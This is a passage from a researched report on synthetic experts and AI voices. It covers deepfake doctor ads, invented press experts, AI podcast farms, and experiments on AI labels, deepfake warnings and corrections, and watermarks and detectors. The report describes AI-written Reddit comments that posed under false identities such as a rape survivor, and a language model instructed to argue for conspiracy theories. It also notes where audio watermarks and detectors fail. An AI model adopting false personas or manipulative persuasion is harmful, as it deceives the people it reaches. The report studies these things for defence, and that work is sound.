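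The attempted purchases show that the ad persuaded at least a few people to act, but not how many. Perumal heard only from those who contacted her, and somebody who fully believed the ad would have had little reason to ask whether it was real. Helyer Donaldson, in *Fears deepfake adverts for medicines putting people at risk*, reports that scammers had copied at least three other doctors in New Zealand to sell diabetes treatments, and that several patients were thought to have bought them.

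### Invented experts in the press

A fake expert can also reach the public through real journalists. Communicate magazine (2026) reports that Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, identified more than 50 supposed experts whom it could not verify. British news outlets had cited them over 1,000 times. Businesses benefit from such quotations because a mention on a news site can raise their own site in search results. Some of the businesses involved had hired agencies to get them mentioned.

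In response to Press Gazette's findings, News UK, Reach and Yahoo News removed stories from their archives and the *Telegraph* apologised to readers, according to Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*. Some journalists may also be fake. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*, describes Press Gazette's doubts about four writers who had published in outlets such as *Forbes* and *HuffPost*.

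NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* reports an attempt to measure how common such experts are. NeoMam staff collected at least 50 examples from each publication, then searched by hand for evidence of each expert on company pages, trade and review sites, and social media. They could not trace 33% of the experts quoted in tabloid articles that came from public relations firms.

That is not a third of all experts in the British press. NeoMam counted people as untraceable if it found them online but saw no sign of the expertise they claimed, so an "untraceable" expert could be a real person with an exaggerated title. A fake with a well-made professional profile would pass. NeoMam is a marketing agency, so it may also have an interest in making its less careful competitors look bad.

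These experts exist only in writing, but software that turns articles into podcasts could easily give them a voice. If a user uploads an article that quotes an invented psychologist, the synthetic hosts may repeat the quotation as a psychologist's opinion. Neither the user nor the developer would have intended to deceive, and a notice that the hosts are synthetic would not disclose that the psychologist is invented.

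### Claimed identities on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some under false identities that would give them authority on the subject, including those of a trauma counsellor, a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

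Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, which provides an unusually useful measure of persuasion. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and no users had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

Deltas are better evidence of influence than a follower count, since the people who gave them had read an argument and publicly conceded something. But the researchers compared their own comments with the forum's usual success rate, which includes hasty replies and jokes, instead of randomly assigning people to receive a human or an AI reply. People can also give a delta for a minor point, and a delta does not show whether the change lasted.

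The experiment also can't show whether the false identities helped, because the researchers did not set out to compare the same argument with and without one. The AI's supply of facts may have mattered more, as it seems to have in later experiments with debaters and canvassers. Arguments from personal experience could be an exception, because a counsellor's or survivor's account of what happened to them is itself the evidence. Readers who learned that the account was invented would have to discard the argument as well as the credential.

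The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained that users had not consented. The researchers then decided not to publish their results formally, so the draft did not go through the review that might have settled some of these questions.

### Podcasts made in bulk

The largest known producer of AI-hosted podcasts, Inception Point AI, is open about using synthetic hosts. The company told the *Hollywood Reporter* in September 2025 that it had more than 5,000 shows and made about 3,000 episodes a week for $1 or less each. It had invented around 50 hosts, some with a speciality, such as the food expert Claire Delish and the gardener Nigel Thistledown.

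Later that autumn, TheWrap reported that the company had released at least 175,000 episodes, with 12 million downloads and 400,000 subscribers. These figures come from the company and are now a year old. If they are right, episodes averaged about 70 downloads each. That overstates the audience, because the industry standard counts a download once an app has fetched a minute of audio, whether or not anyone plays it.

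An episode that costs $1 to make can be profitable with an audience of 70, which would be too few for most professional podcasts. The company said that it needed only about 20 listeners to cover its costs. This makes it worth producing programmes on almost any subject, including ones that no human expert would have time to cover.

It also makes errors hard to find. If each episode lasted ten minutes, a fact-checker would need 500 hours to hear one week's output. Few episodes would be popular enough to attract attention, but their mistakes could still reach many people in total. Errors are also hard to find in the programmes people make for themselves with tools like Gemini Notebook, which usually have one listener and appear in no public directory.

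### Authorised voices

Investigations of fraud leave out honest uses, so they can't show what proportion of synthetic experts are deceptive. Some honest uses give people access to knowledge they would otherwise miss. In 2023, Spotify began testing podcast translations in clones of the hosts' voices, with their permission, so that a listener could hear an English interview in Spanish. In 2024, the American congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, who had lost much of her ability to speak to a brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives through a clone of her voice made from her old speeches.

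In medicine, the pilot study *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* presents synthetic doctors as a way to give many patients personalised explanations. A doctor could approve a script about wound care, and software could deliver it in languages the doctor doesn't speak, though someone else would have to check each translation. Patients used to these avatars may also be less surprised when a fake one appears, so clinics would need to tell them where to find the real ones.

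### How often people meet synthetic experts, and whether trust suffers

Survey estimates of exposure to deepfakes vary widely depending on the question. In 2024, 43% of people aged 16 and over told the British regulator Ofcom that they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. In a survey of 1,403 British adults for the Alan Turing Institute, about 15% reported seeing harmful deepfakes, a category that included scams and health misinformation. About half had seen deepfakes of celebrities, many of which are jokes.

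Neither survey measured exposure to synthetic experts in particular. More importantly, the answers depend on whether respondents can tell fake experts from real ones. They would fail to report a fake cardiologist they believed was real, and would report a real one they wrongly suspected was fake. Listening tests suggest both mistakes are common, so surveys of exposure mainly measure how often people think they have encountered a fake.

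The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey in 48 countries, found that more people expected AI to make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy, by 18 percentage points. Because this is a prediction about news in general, it doesn't show that anyone has stopped believing audio, or that synthetic experts were the reason.

Doctors who have been copied report a more direct effect on trust. A deepfake of Jonathan Shaw, a diabetes specialist in Melbourne, disparaged the standard drug metformin, and his institute received dozens of calls about it. Shaw told InSight+ (2025) that people who find out about the deepfake "become less trusting of this kind of information". This is one doctor's impression, and the patients who called were probably among the most concerned.

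An experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) suggests how such a loss of trust could happen. They showed 2,005 British people versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not fool significantly more people than a version that revealed the trick, but they left more people unsure whether the video was real. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less, though the uncertainty may not have caused the distrust.

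Surveys that measure trust in "health information online" don't distinguish useful suspicion of miracle cures from a harmful loss of trust in genuine advice. Asking Perumal's patients separately about the advertisement and her 117 genuine videos would be more useful.

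## Experiments on labels, warnings and corrections

People use the word "disclosure" for at least four different messages. In the earlier example of the synthetic nutritionist who says that a supplement prevents migraines, a notice could state that AI made the voice, that the claim is false, that the speaker is trying to sell listeners something, or that the nutritionist and the degree are invented.

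Whether a voice is AI-generated, whether its claim is false and whether the speaker has a financial motive are separate questions. An AI can read out sound advice with nothing to sell, and a real nutritionist can make the false claim for money. Telling listeners about each also requires different knowledge. Software can attach an AI label when it creates a file, but calling the claim false requires evidence about migraines, and finding the motive may take months of reporting.

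### "AI made this"

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports the best test of an AI label on an argument. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They chose policies on which few people have firm views, to give the messages a good chance of persuading.

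Some participants were told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and the rest were told nothing about its author. Everyone rated their agreement with the message's position from 0 to 100 before and after reading it. Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average.

| Label | Rise in agreement | Accuracy rating out of 100 |
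|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because most proposed laws would leave human work unlabeled. In that comparison, given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 points, or just under a fifth.

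The researchers counted 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group as believing the label, so participants had not simply missed it. The test was lenient, though, and also passed people who had not wondered about the author until asked. The label's wording is a better reason for caution. "Expert AI model" presents the AI as an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have a larger effect. The label was also redundant for some people, since 31% of those who saw no label already thought that AI had written the text.

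Labels did reduce belief in a study of images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, a note that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

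The two results probably differ because pictures and arguments support a claim in different ways. A photograph of an event is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made the image removes the evidence. But a correct figure for college sports revenue supports an argument equally well whether it comes from a machine or a professor.

Synthetic experts support their claims with both testimony and explanation. A claim like "Two hundred of my patients stopped having migraines" loses all its force once listeners know there were no patients, while an accurate summary of a published trial should lose much less. An AI label should therefore weaken testimony more than explanation, but neither experiment tested this.

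### When an AI label makes people more receptive

An AI label can also help a message. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, report four preregistered experiments in which 2,116 people received arguments against their own position on subjects such as universal healthcare, vaccination and gun control. Everyone in an experiment received the same argument, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human.

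In one experiment, participants rated ChatGPT as less biased than a human expert on healthcare (4.21 against 5.06), less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54) and more informative (6.35 against 5.82). In another, people who thought an AI had written the argument about vaccination were more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share it and read further, than those who thought the argument came from a social media influencer. An argument about gun control left people with slightly warmer feelings towards the other side when they attributed it to an AI instead of an advocacy group.

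This is decent support for the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and impartial. But influencers and advocacy groups have obvious motives, so the AI may have done better partly because it was compared with sources that are easy to distrust. None of the experiments had an unlabelled version, so they can't show whether adding an AI label to an anonymous voice would make people more receptive. They mostly measured openness, and the evidence that people changed their minds is only preliminary.

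The experiments fit the policy result better than they seem to. Listeners are likely to suspect a human expert of taking sides on healthcare or guns, but they have less reason to be suspicious on subjects where they don't take a side themselves. The AI label would then have an advantage only on divisive subjects.

In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala points out that the findings do not depend on whether the information is accurate, so greater openness could also help misinformation spread. A dishonest campaign could truthfully label its synthetic host and benefit from the host's apparent neutrality.

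### Trust in the person who used AI

People who admit to using AI are usually trusted less, as Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The Transparency Dilemma*. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes their 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

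This is compatible with the result on policy arguments, because Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person or firm that had used AI, while the policy experiment measured how far a message changed opinions. The label in the policy experiment also named the AI as the author, so readers had no person or firm to blame for using it.

Both patterns can appear in one experiment. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but thought no worse of the advice and were just as willing to use it. In another experiment it covers, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the source, especially compared with a human expert. However, how persuasive people find an argument can differ from how much it changes their own opinion.

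Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined why people who disclose using AI are trusted less. Their experiment suggests that disclosure makes others see the work as less normal for the job, then the person as less committed, and finally as less authentic. A podcaster who lets a voice clone read an AI-written script might raise all three doubts, while an unnamed synthetic host raises fewer because listeners never expected effort from it.

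Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked its output. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. A podcaster who expects to be found out is therefore better off disclosing it, but one who thinks exposure is unlikely has a reason to say nothing.

### "This is false"

A warning that content is false gives people a direct reason to reject a claim, and it seems to work somewhat better than an AI label. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label that called the image false lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and one that called it manipulated lowered belief by 0.27, but only the latter was significantly more effective than the AI label. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

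In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a larger gap for news headlines. Labelling a headline AI-generated reduced its perceived accuracy only a third as much as labelling it false. Participants evidently understood that the two labels mean different things.

A deepfake warning means that a recording is worthless as evidence, but the event it describes may still have happened. For example, somebody could fake a confession by a person who was guilty. If viewers know nothing about a case except that the confession is fake, they should therefore answer that they can't tell whether the person is guilty.

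In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some people first saw a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others first saw only a reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

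The table shows participants' average answers in the second experiment when asked whether the official was guilty. The scale ran from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Some participants saw a real recording of an actor performing the same script.

| Warning | Deepfake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
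| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Compared with the control group's average of −0.29, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, though that percentage is very approximate because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

The video still influenced many people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 54% of those 52 still judged the official guilty because of what the video contained, compared with 12% of the control group. In a third experiment, which used a different technology and a milder offence, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The share who believed the confession because of the video fell from 88% without a warning to 56% with one.

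The artificial setting may exaggerate the problem. Participants knew nothing else about the official, whereas someone who sees a fake of a real doctor can look up what the doctor has said elsewhere. Some participants may also have treated the video as a clue in a story instead of asking whether it was evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a more explicit warning and a much larger sample. Their 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a synthetic woman on a community podcast name a local politician as the driver. The warning said that somebody had flagged the video as a deepfake, so "the content is likely to be false". It substantially reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people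 who saw it still believed in that guilt more than those who had not watched the video. A deepfake therefore seems to influence people even when the warning is explicit, although this case was also fictional.

The researchers suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. If a warning discredits the only witness without identifying the driver, people may keep the discredited answer because they have no other. If so, a warning about a supplement should work better if it also includes what does help with migraines.

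A Canadian experiment gives a more favourable picture of warnings. In *Antecedents of Trust in Deepfakes*, Gal and Bulgurcu (2025) showed 326 university students deepfakes on a mock social media site, with or without a disclaimer and with many or few likes and comments. In one video, Barack Obama appeared to ask for donations, and in the other, the television doctor and government official Mehmet Oz appeared to promote a pseudoscientific health product (Toronto Metropolitan University, *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age*, 2026).

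An on-screen statement that the video was a deepfake lowered students' ratings of the information and its source, which reduced their trust. A small percentage of students still trusted the videos enough to follow the instructions to click a link and make a small payment. The result is encouraging because deepfakes of doctors selling health products are a common kind of synthetic expert. But the experiment mainly measured trust, and the disclaimer might have reduced belief in the product's benefits by much less.

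Convincing people that a recording is fake doesn't necessarily undo its other effects. PsyPost describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations, though most of that damage faded within a week.

### "This speaker wants to persuade you"

According to the persuasion knowledge model, people resist persuasion mainly when they recognize a motive behind it, and a persuasion warning informs them of that motive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in September 2026 with 3,208 Americans. All of them typed to a language model that was trying to change their political views, usually by arguing against their initial position.

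Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, make honest mistakes, and emphasise one side of an issue. It also said that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%).

That is a much larger reduction than the policy experiment would allow for an AI label. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the persuasion experiment used typed conversations and the policy experiment used a single message. But participants in both groups of the persuasion experiment had just answered questions about their trust in AI, so they presumably knew they were talking to an AI. If so, the warning's effect was in addition to any effect of that knowledge.

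The estimate of "about half" is less certain than its margin of error suggests. On a 100-point scale, the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, and the warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, which looks closer to a quarter. Dividing one average by the other is only a rough check, because Orchinik and Rand calculated them separately and weighted the topics differently. The 8.4 is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning clearly helped, but its proportional effect may be smaller in other settings.

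Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue. This detail did not significantly improve the warning. The reduction was 3.5 points with it and 3.2 without, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful difference. A general warning would be far easier to apply to podcasts, because nobody would need to work out which way each one leans.

The warning also mentioned errors and one-sided evidence, so the experiment can't show that learning the motive alone made people resist. That seems doubtful, because Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot still changed people's minds, and Van Zant and Berger's notice about payment did not significantly weaken the effect of a persuasive voice. The most useful part of the warning may have been the statement that an AI can select its evidence, because it gives people something to look for.

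### "This person is not a real expert"

The second experiment by Spearing and colleagues comes closest to testing this message. They used the podcast video of the supposed accident again with another 1,250 people, but added a spoken introduction in a synthetic voice. It described the witness either as a doctor and "respected local GP" or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Some participants also saw the deepfake warning.

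People who heard the unfavourable introduction were less convinced of the politician's guilt. The introduction accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings and the deepfake warning for about 6%. Together, they reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with the version that had the GP and no warning.

The warning reduced belief more when the witness was a respected doctor than when the witness had been discredited, probably because the doctor had more credibility to lose. This suggests that labels work best on fakes of the most respected people, which is encouraging for those whom fraudsters impersonate.

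The study is still weak evidence about false credentials. The researchers compared a respectable witness with a disreputable one without including a neutral introduction, so they can't separate the effect of the doctor's title from that of the fraud convictions. Medical training also doesn't make someone better at recognising a driver, and the researchers never told participants that the GP had not qualified.

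Listeners who discover that a speaker's expert title is false would learn that the speaker lacks the claimed knowledge and that somebody lied to them. Losing the title may have little effect by itself, since Boissin and colleagues found that calling an AI an "expert" made no significant difference. Exposing the lie could have a much larger effect and leave the speaker less credible than someone who never claimed a title. Researchers could test this by comparing a false doctor who is exposed, one who is not, and the same voice with no title.

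The message also suits invented experts better than voice clones. The fake advertisement with the eye surgeon Divya Perumal attributed a false endorsement to a real expert. A notice questioning Perumal's credentials would have added to the harm, whereas "Dr Perumal did not say this" would have been accurate.

### Correcting a false belief afterwards

Prompt, detailed corrections can work very well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it in a typed conversation. The paper is an expanded version of the research on promoting conspiracy theories described earlier. Its most useful addition here is the results from after the researchers admitted the deception.

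The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted each false claim from the first. In the first experiment, the misleading conversation had raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the correction lowered it by 19.2. In the second, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. Participants in both experiments ended up believing the theory significantly less than they had before the experiment.

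This result is more hopeful than those of the deepfake experiments, where some influence remained. One likely reason is that the correction addressed particular claims, while a deepfake warning is only about the recording. For example, a participant who had heard that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft learned that the trails are condensation, which gave them another explanation for what they had seen. Participants also discovered that the first AI had deceived them, which may have made them reject its whole case.

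The conditions were unusually favourable to the correction. It reached every participant in the analysis within minutes, and it came from researchers who knew exactly what the AI had said. People who hear a false podcast will probably never hear a correction written for it. The researchers also measured belief straight after the correction, so they would have missed any influence the original claims regained later through something like the sleeper effect.

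A warning beforehand may make a later correction more effective. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning about AI's mistakes didn't work by itself but strengthened a later correction enough to eliminate a misleading article's influence. An AI label that seems to have no effect at first could still help people accept a later correction.

Preventing the false claims is better still. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments while promoting conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the earlier experiments. This safeguard depends on the people who run the AI, and someone creating a fake doctor has no reason to use it.

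### Unlabelled fakes and doubted truths

Labels can make unlabelled material seem more credible. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw this mix rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect, because readers can take a missing warning as a sign that somebody has checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

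The same could happen with synthetic voices. If listeners get used to hearing AI notices on honest programmes, a fake cardiologist without one may sound more human than before. This problem could grow as honest producers label more reliably, since fraudsters have no reason to label their own recordings. The headline experiments are only indirect evidence, because they concerned whether headlines were true, not where a recording came from.

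Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Clark and Lewandowsky's reminder that deepfakes exist made people less convinced by the real confession, lowering its average rating from 2.18 to 1.49, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. The reminder lowered belief in the fake by twice as much, though the experiment was too small to show that it affected fakes more. The researchers recommend avoiding such general reminders.

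Wrongly calling the real video a deepfake lowered its average further, to 1.29. In the third experiment, the same mistake had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Someone caught in a genuine recording could try to exploit such doubts by claiming it is fake, a benefit that legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

A warning can also make people doubt the material around a fake. Participants who saw Spearing and colleagues' deepfake warning rated the spoken introduction as less reliable too, although the warning was about the video. That was reasonable, because the introduction came with the fake. But it would be harmful if a warning about one clip made listeners doubt a real doctor who appeared after it.

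An AI label can undermine accurate material. Altay and Gilardi's participants trusted headlines labelled as AI-generated less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had produced them entirely and without supervision. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. The result also shows that the lack of effect found for policy arguments doesn't extend to all kinds of content.

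The Debrief describes a study in which disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. This is a surprising result from a single study, so researchers should replicate it before anyone bases a policy on it. But it shows why experiments need to test both true and false messages.

Orchinik and Rand's persuasion warning did better on one measure, general trust in AI, which fell by only 0.8 points out of 100. That fall was not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. The warning could still make people resist a chatbot that gives them good medical advice.

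### How much of this evidence comes from audio

None of the main experiments in this section used sound alone. Three used video with a speaker, while the others used text, pictures or examples of people's work.

| Study | Material | Message | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | Written arguments | An expert AI wrote this | Agreement with a policy position |
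| Wittenberg and colleagues | Images in posts | AI-generated, manipulated, false or misleading | Belief in the post's claim |
| Lu and colleagues | Written arguments | The source is an AI | Openness to the other side |
| Schilke and Reimann | Work such as grading and design | Someone used AI | Trust in that person or firm |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Video with speech | This is a deepfake | Belief in a confession |
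| Gal and Bulgurcu | Video of a well-known person | This is a deepfake | Trust |
| Spearing and colleagues | Podcast-style video with an AI voice | This is a deepfake; the speaker is disreputable | Belief in an accusation |
| Orchinik and Rand | Typed conversation | AI may try to persuade you | Change in political attitudes |
| Costello and colleagues | Typed conversation | The AI misled you, and these claims are false | Belief in a conspiracy theory |

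The podcast inoculation experiment used audio but did not test a simple label. Hebbel-Seeger's study of 60 people also used audio, but the problem with its rating scale remains unresolved.

Spearing and colleagues also varied the witness's accent in their first experiment, using either a British or an Indian one. The British participants found the Indian-accented version more convincing. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people often judge speakers with a foreign accent as less credible. They suggest that listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent, which would fit with participants rating the British voice as more fake. The warning was about equally effective with both accents. This is a reason to expect deepfake warnings to work across different synthetic voices, but two voices are far too few to be sure.

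A disclosure is easier to miss in audio than it was in these experiments. A written label can stay on screen throughout a video, but a spoken notice lasts a few seconds, and someone who joins late or is crossing a road may miss it. A notice in a podcast app helps only listeners who look at their phones. Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, showed their warning on screen by itself for at least five seconds before the video began.

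### What happens when listeners miss the label

A hypothetical sum shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI-generated podcast raises belief in a false claim by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Its label halves the effect for people who notice it, but only 40% of listeners do. The average effect is then:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 points

A label that halves the effect in an experiment would reduce it by only a fifth in practice. All these figures are invented, and the real share of podcast listeners who notice a label could be higher or lower.

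The average would fall to 6 points if the label removed the effect completely for the 40% who noticed it, or if it stayed as weak as before but 80% of listeners noticed it. Most of the experiments above tested how strongly a message works on people who have almost certainly seen it, so they provide little evidence about getting more people to notice a label, which may be easier than making it stronger. For example, a producer could repeat a short notice after each break without finding a more persuasive wording.

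The calculation also assumes that people who notice labels are otherwise like those who don't. If the most attentive listeners were already sceptical, the podcast would have affected them less, and the label would prevent less than 2 points of false belief on average. The label also doesn't protect people who hear a clip of the programme that leaves it out.

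## Technical tests and rules for marking the origin of audio

If someone cuts the spoken label out of a clip, software can sometimes still identify the audio as synthetic from a signed record attached to the file, a watermark hidden in the sound, or the faint traces that speech synthesis leaves. These tools can show only how the audio was made, not whether the synthetic nutritionist's supplement prevents migraines or whether the nutritionist has a degree.

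### What each tool can prove

Signed metadata is a record of a file's history, usually stored inside the file alongside the audio. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others set up in 2021. Its records are called Content Credentials.

When a speech generator that supports the standard finishes a recording, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the audio. It adds statements such as "AI generated this" and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the audio has changed.

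A valid signature proves that the key's owner vouched for those statements about this exact recording, but the statements could still be wrong. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) similarly says that valid credentials can document how someone produced an image file, but not whether the event it shows took place.

A watermark is a pattern of changes to the sound, too small to hear, that matching software can detect. The best-known is Google's SynthID. Google had marked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI started adding SynthID to supported audio from its tools on 31 July 2026.

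Finding a SynthID watermark is strong evidence that a participating tool made or altered at least part of the recording. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the voice is human, because a tool that doesn't use SynthID may have generated it.

The result can also depend on which tool people use to check. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that recognises audio from Google and from partners such as OpenAI. But Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that the Gemini chatbot recognises only content from Google's own tools. Someone who asks Gemini about a voice made with ChatGPT could therefore get a negative answer, even though the public detector would identify the recording.

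An automatic detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the audio. Developers train a model to tell real and synthetic recordings apart using many examples of each. The model then gives each new recording a score, and the user chooses how high a score counts as fake. The score is an estimate based on resemblance to the training recordings, so the detector works best on voices similar to those.

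| Tool | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The key's owner vouched for this exact file | Very little, since many files never had credentials or lost them |
| Watermark | A participating tool produced at least part of the sound | No participating tool did, or the mark is gone |
| Detector | The sound resembles synthetic speech | The sound does not resemble the synthetic speech that the detector knows |

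### One podcast from software to kitchen

Suppose a marketing agency generates a 15-minute programme in which a host interviews the synthetic nutritionist. The speech service adds Content Credentials and a watermark. The agency then edits and publishes the programme, and somebody plays it while cooking.

| Step | Content Credentials | Watermark | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Valid | Present throughout | Nothing yet; the agency can check both marks |
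| Editing, with music and a human introduction added | Valid only if the editing software signs the new version | Present in the synthetic parts | Nothing |
| Compression to MP3 | Valid only if the software signs again | Usually survives | Nothing |
| Upload to a podcast host | Often lost | Usually survives | Something, if the agency writes a notice or the app displays a label |
| Playback on a speaker | Gone, because only sound leaves the speaker | May survive but is inaudible | Only what a spoken notice says |

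Honest editing invalidates a signature just as tampering does, because any change to the audio changes its hash. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore signs a new record that refers to the old one. But a single program without that support can break the link to the earlier records, even if everyone involved wanted to keep it.

Credentials may also fail to inform audiences once a file is uploaded. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Podcasts pose a further problem because hosting companies often convert episodes to a standard format and insert different ads for different listeners. Podcast apps also take an episode's title and description from a separate feed, so they can display them without reading the credentials in the audio file.

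Detectors work badly when a suspicious listener uses a phone to record audio from a loudspeaker. *EchoFake*, a test described in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), used real and fake speech that researchers had played through loudspeakers and recorded again. Detectors that had not been trained on such recordings had equal error rates of 38% to 56%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing would give 50%.

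The person cooking will therefore probably learn that the nutritionist is synthetic only if a voice in the programme says so.

### How well watermarks and detectors work

Watermarks usually remain detectable after ordinary compression. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared a new watermark with two established ones after heavy MP3 and AAC compression. Software detected each watermark in at least 96.7% of marked recordings and falsely detected a watermark in at most 1% of unmarked recordings.

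Results were much less consistent with newer compression methods that use AI to rebuild the sound. Software found nearly all the marks or none, depending on the watermark and the compression method. *NeuMark* (2026) reports a similar contrast. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) points out that such methods are now widely used for compression and speech generation, so this inconsistency could become a problem for honest producers too.

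Developers ran these comparisons partly to promote their own watermarks, so the results are not fully independent. The good results under ordinary compression are still fairly convincing, because the rival watermarks also did well. But the comparison of three watermarks did not include SynthID, and those three differed so much that SynthID may not behave like any of them.

Detectors' results vary more. In Müller and Choong's 2026 study, a detector was right 94.5% of the time, about 25 percentage points better than the people who played the study's game. It scored above 84% on every family of synthetic voices.

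Detectors can perform close to chance on audio from outside the laboratory. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a test in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on deepfakes collected from social media in 14 languages. In another test, on audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time.

A companion paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), reports results for 11 publicly downloadable detectors. Nine scored between 48% and 63%, and one labelled every clip fake. The paper attributes the low scores to old training data, since most such detectors learned from voices made with systems from 2018 or earlier. Neural Defend sells a detector, so it has an interest in showing that free ones fail, but other organisations produced the figures.

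Recording conditions can also cause detection errors. *AUDDT* (2025) gives the example of conference calls, where software removes background noise and then compresses the speech. A detector trained only on clean recordings may misclassify real speech as synthetic because of this processing. Many podcasts include interviews recorded over such calls, so detectors could be particularly likely to flag their human guests as synthetic.

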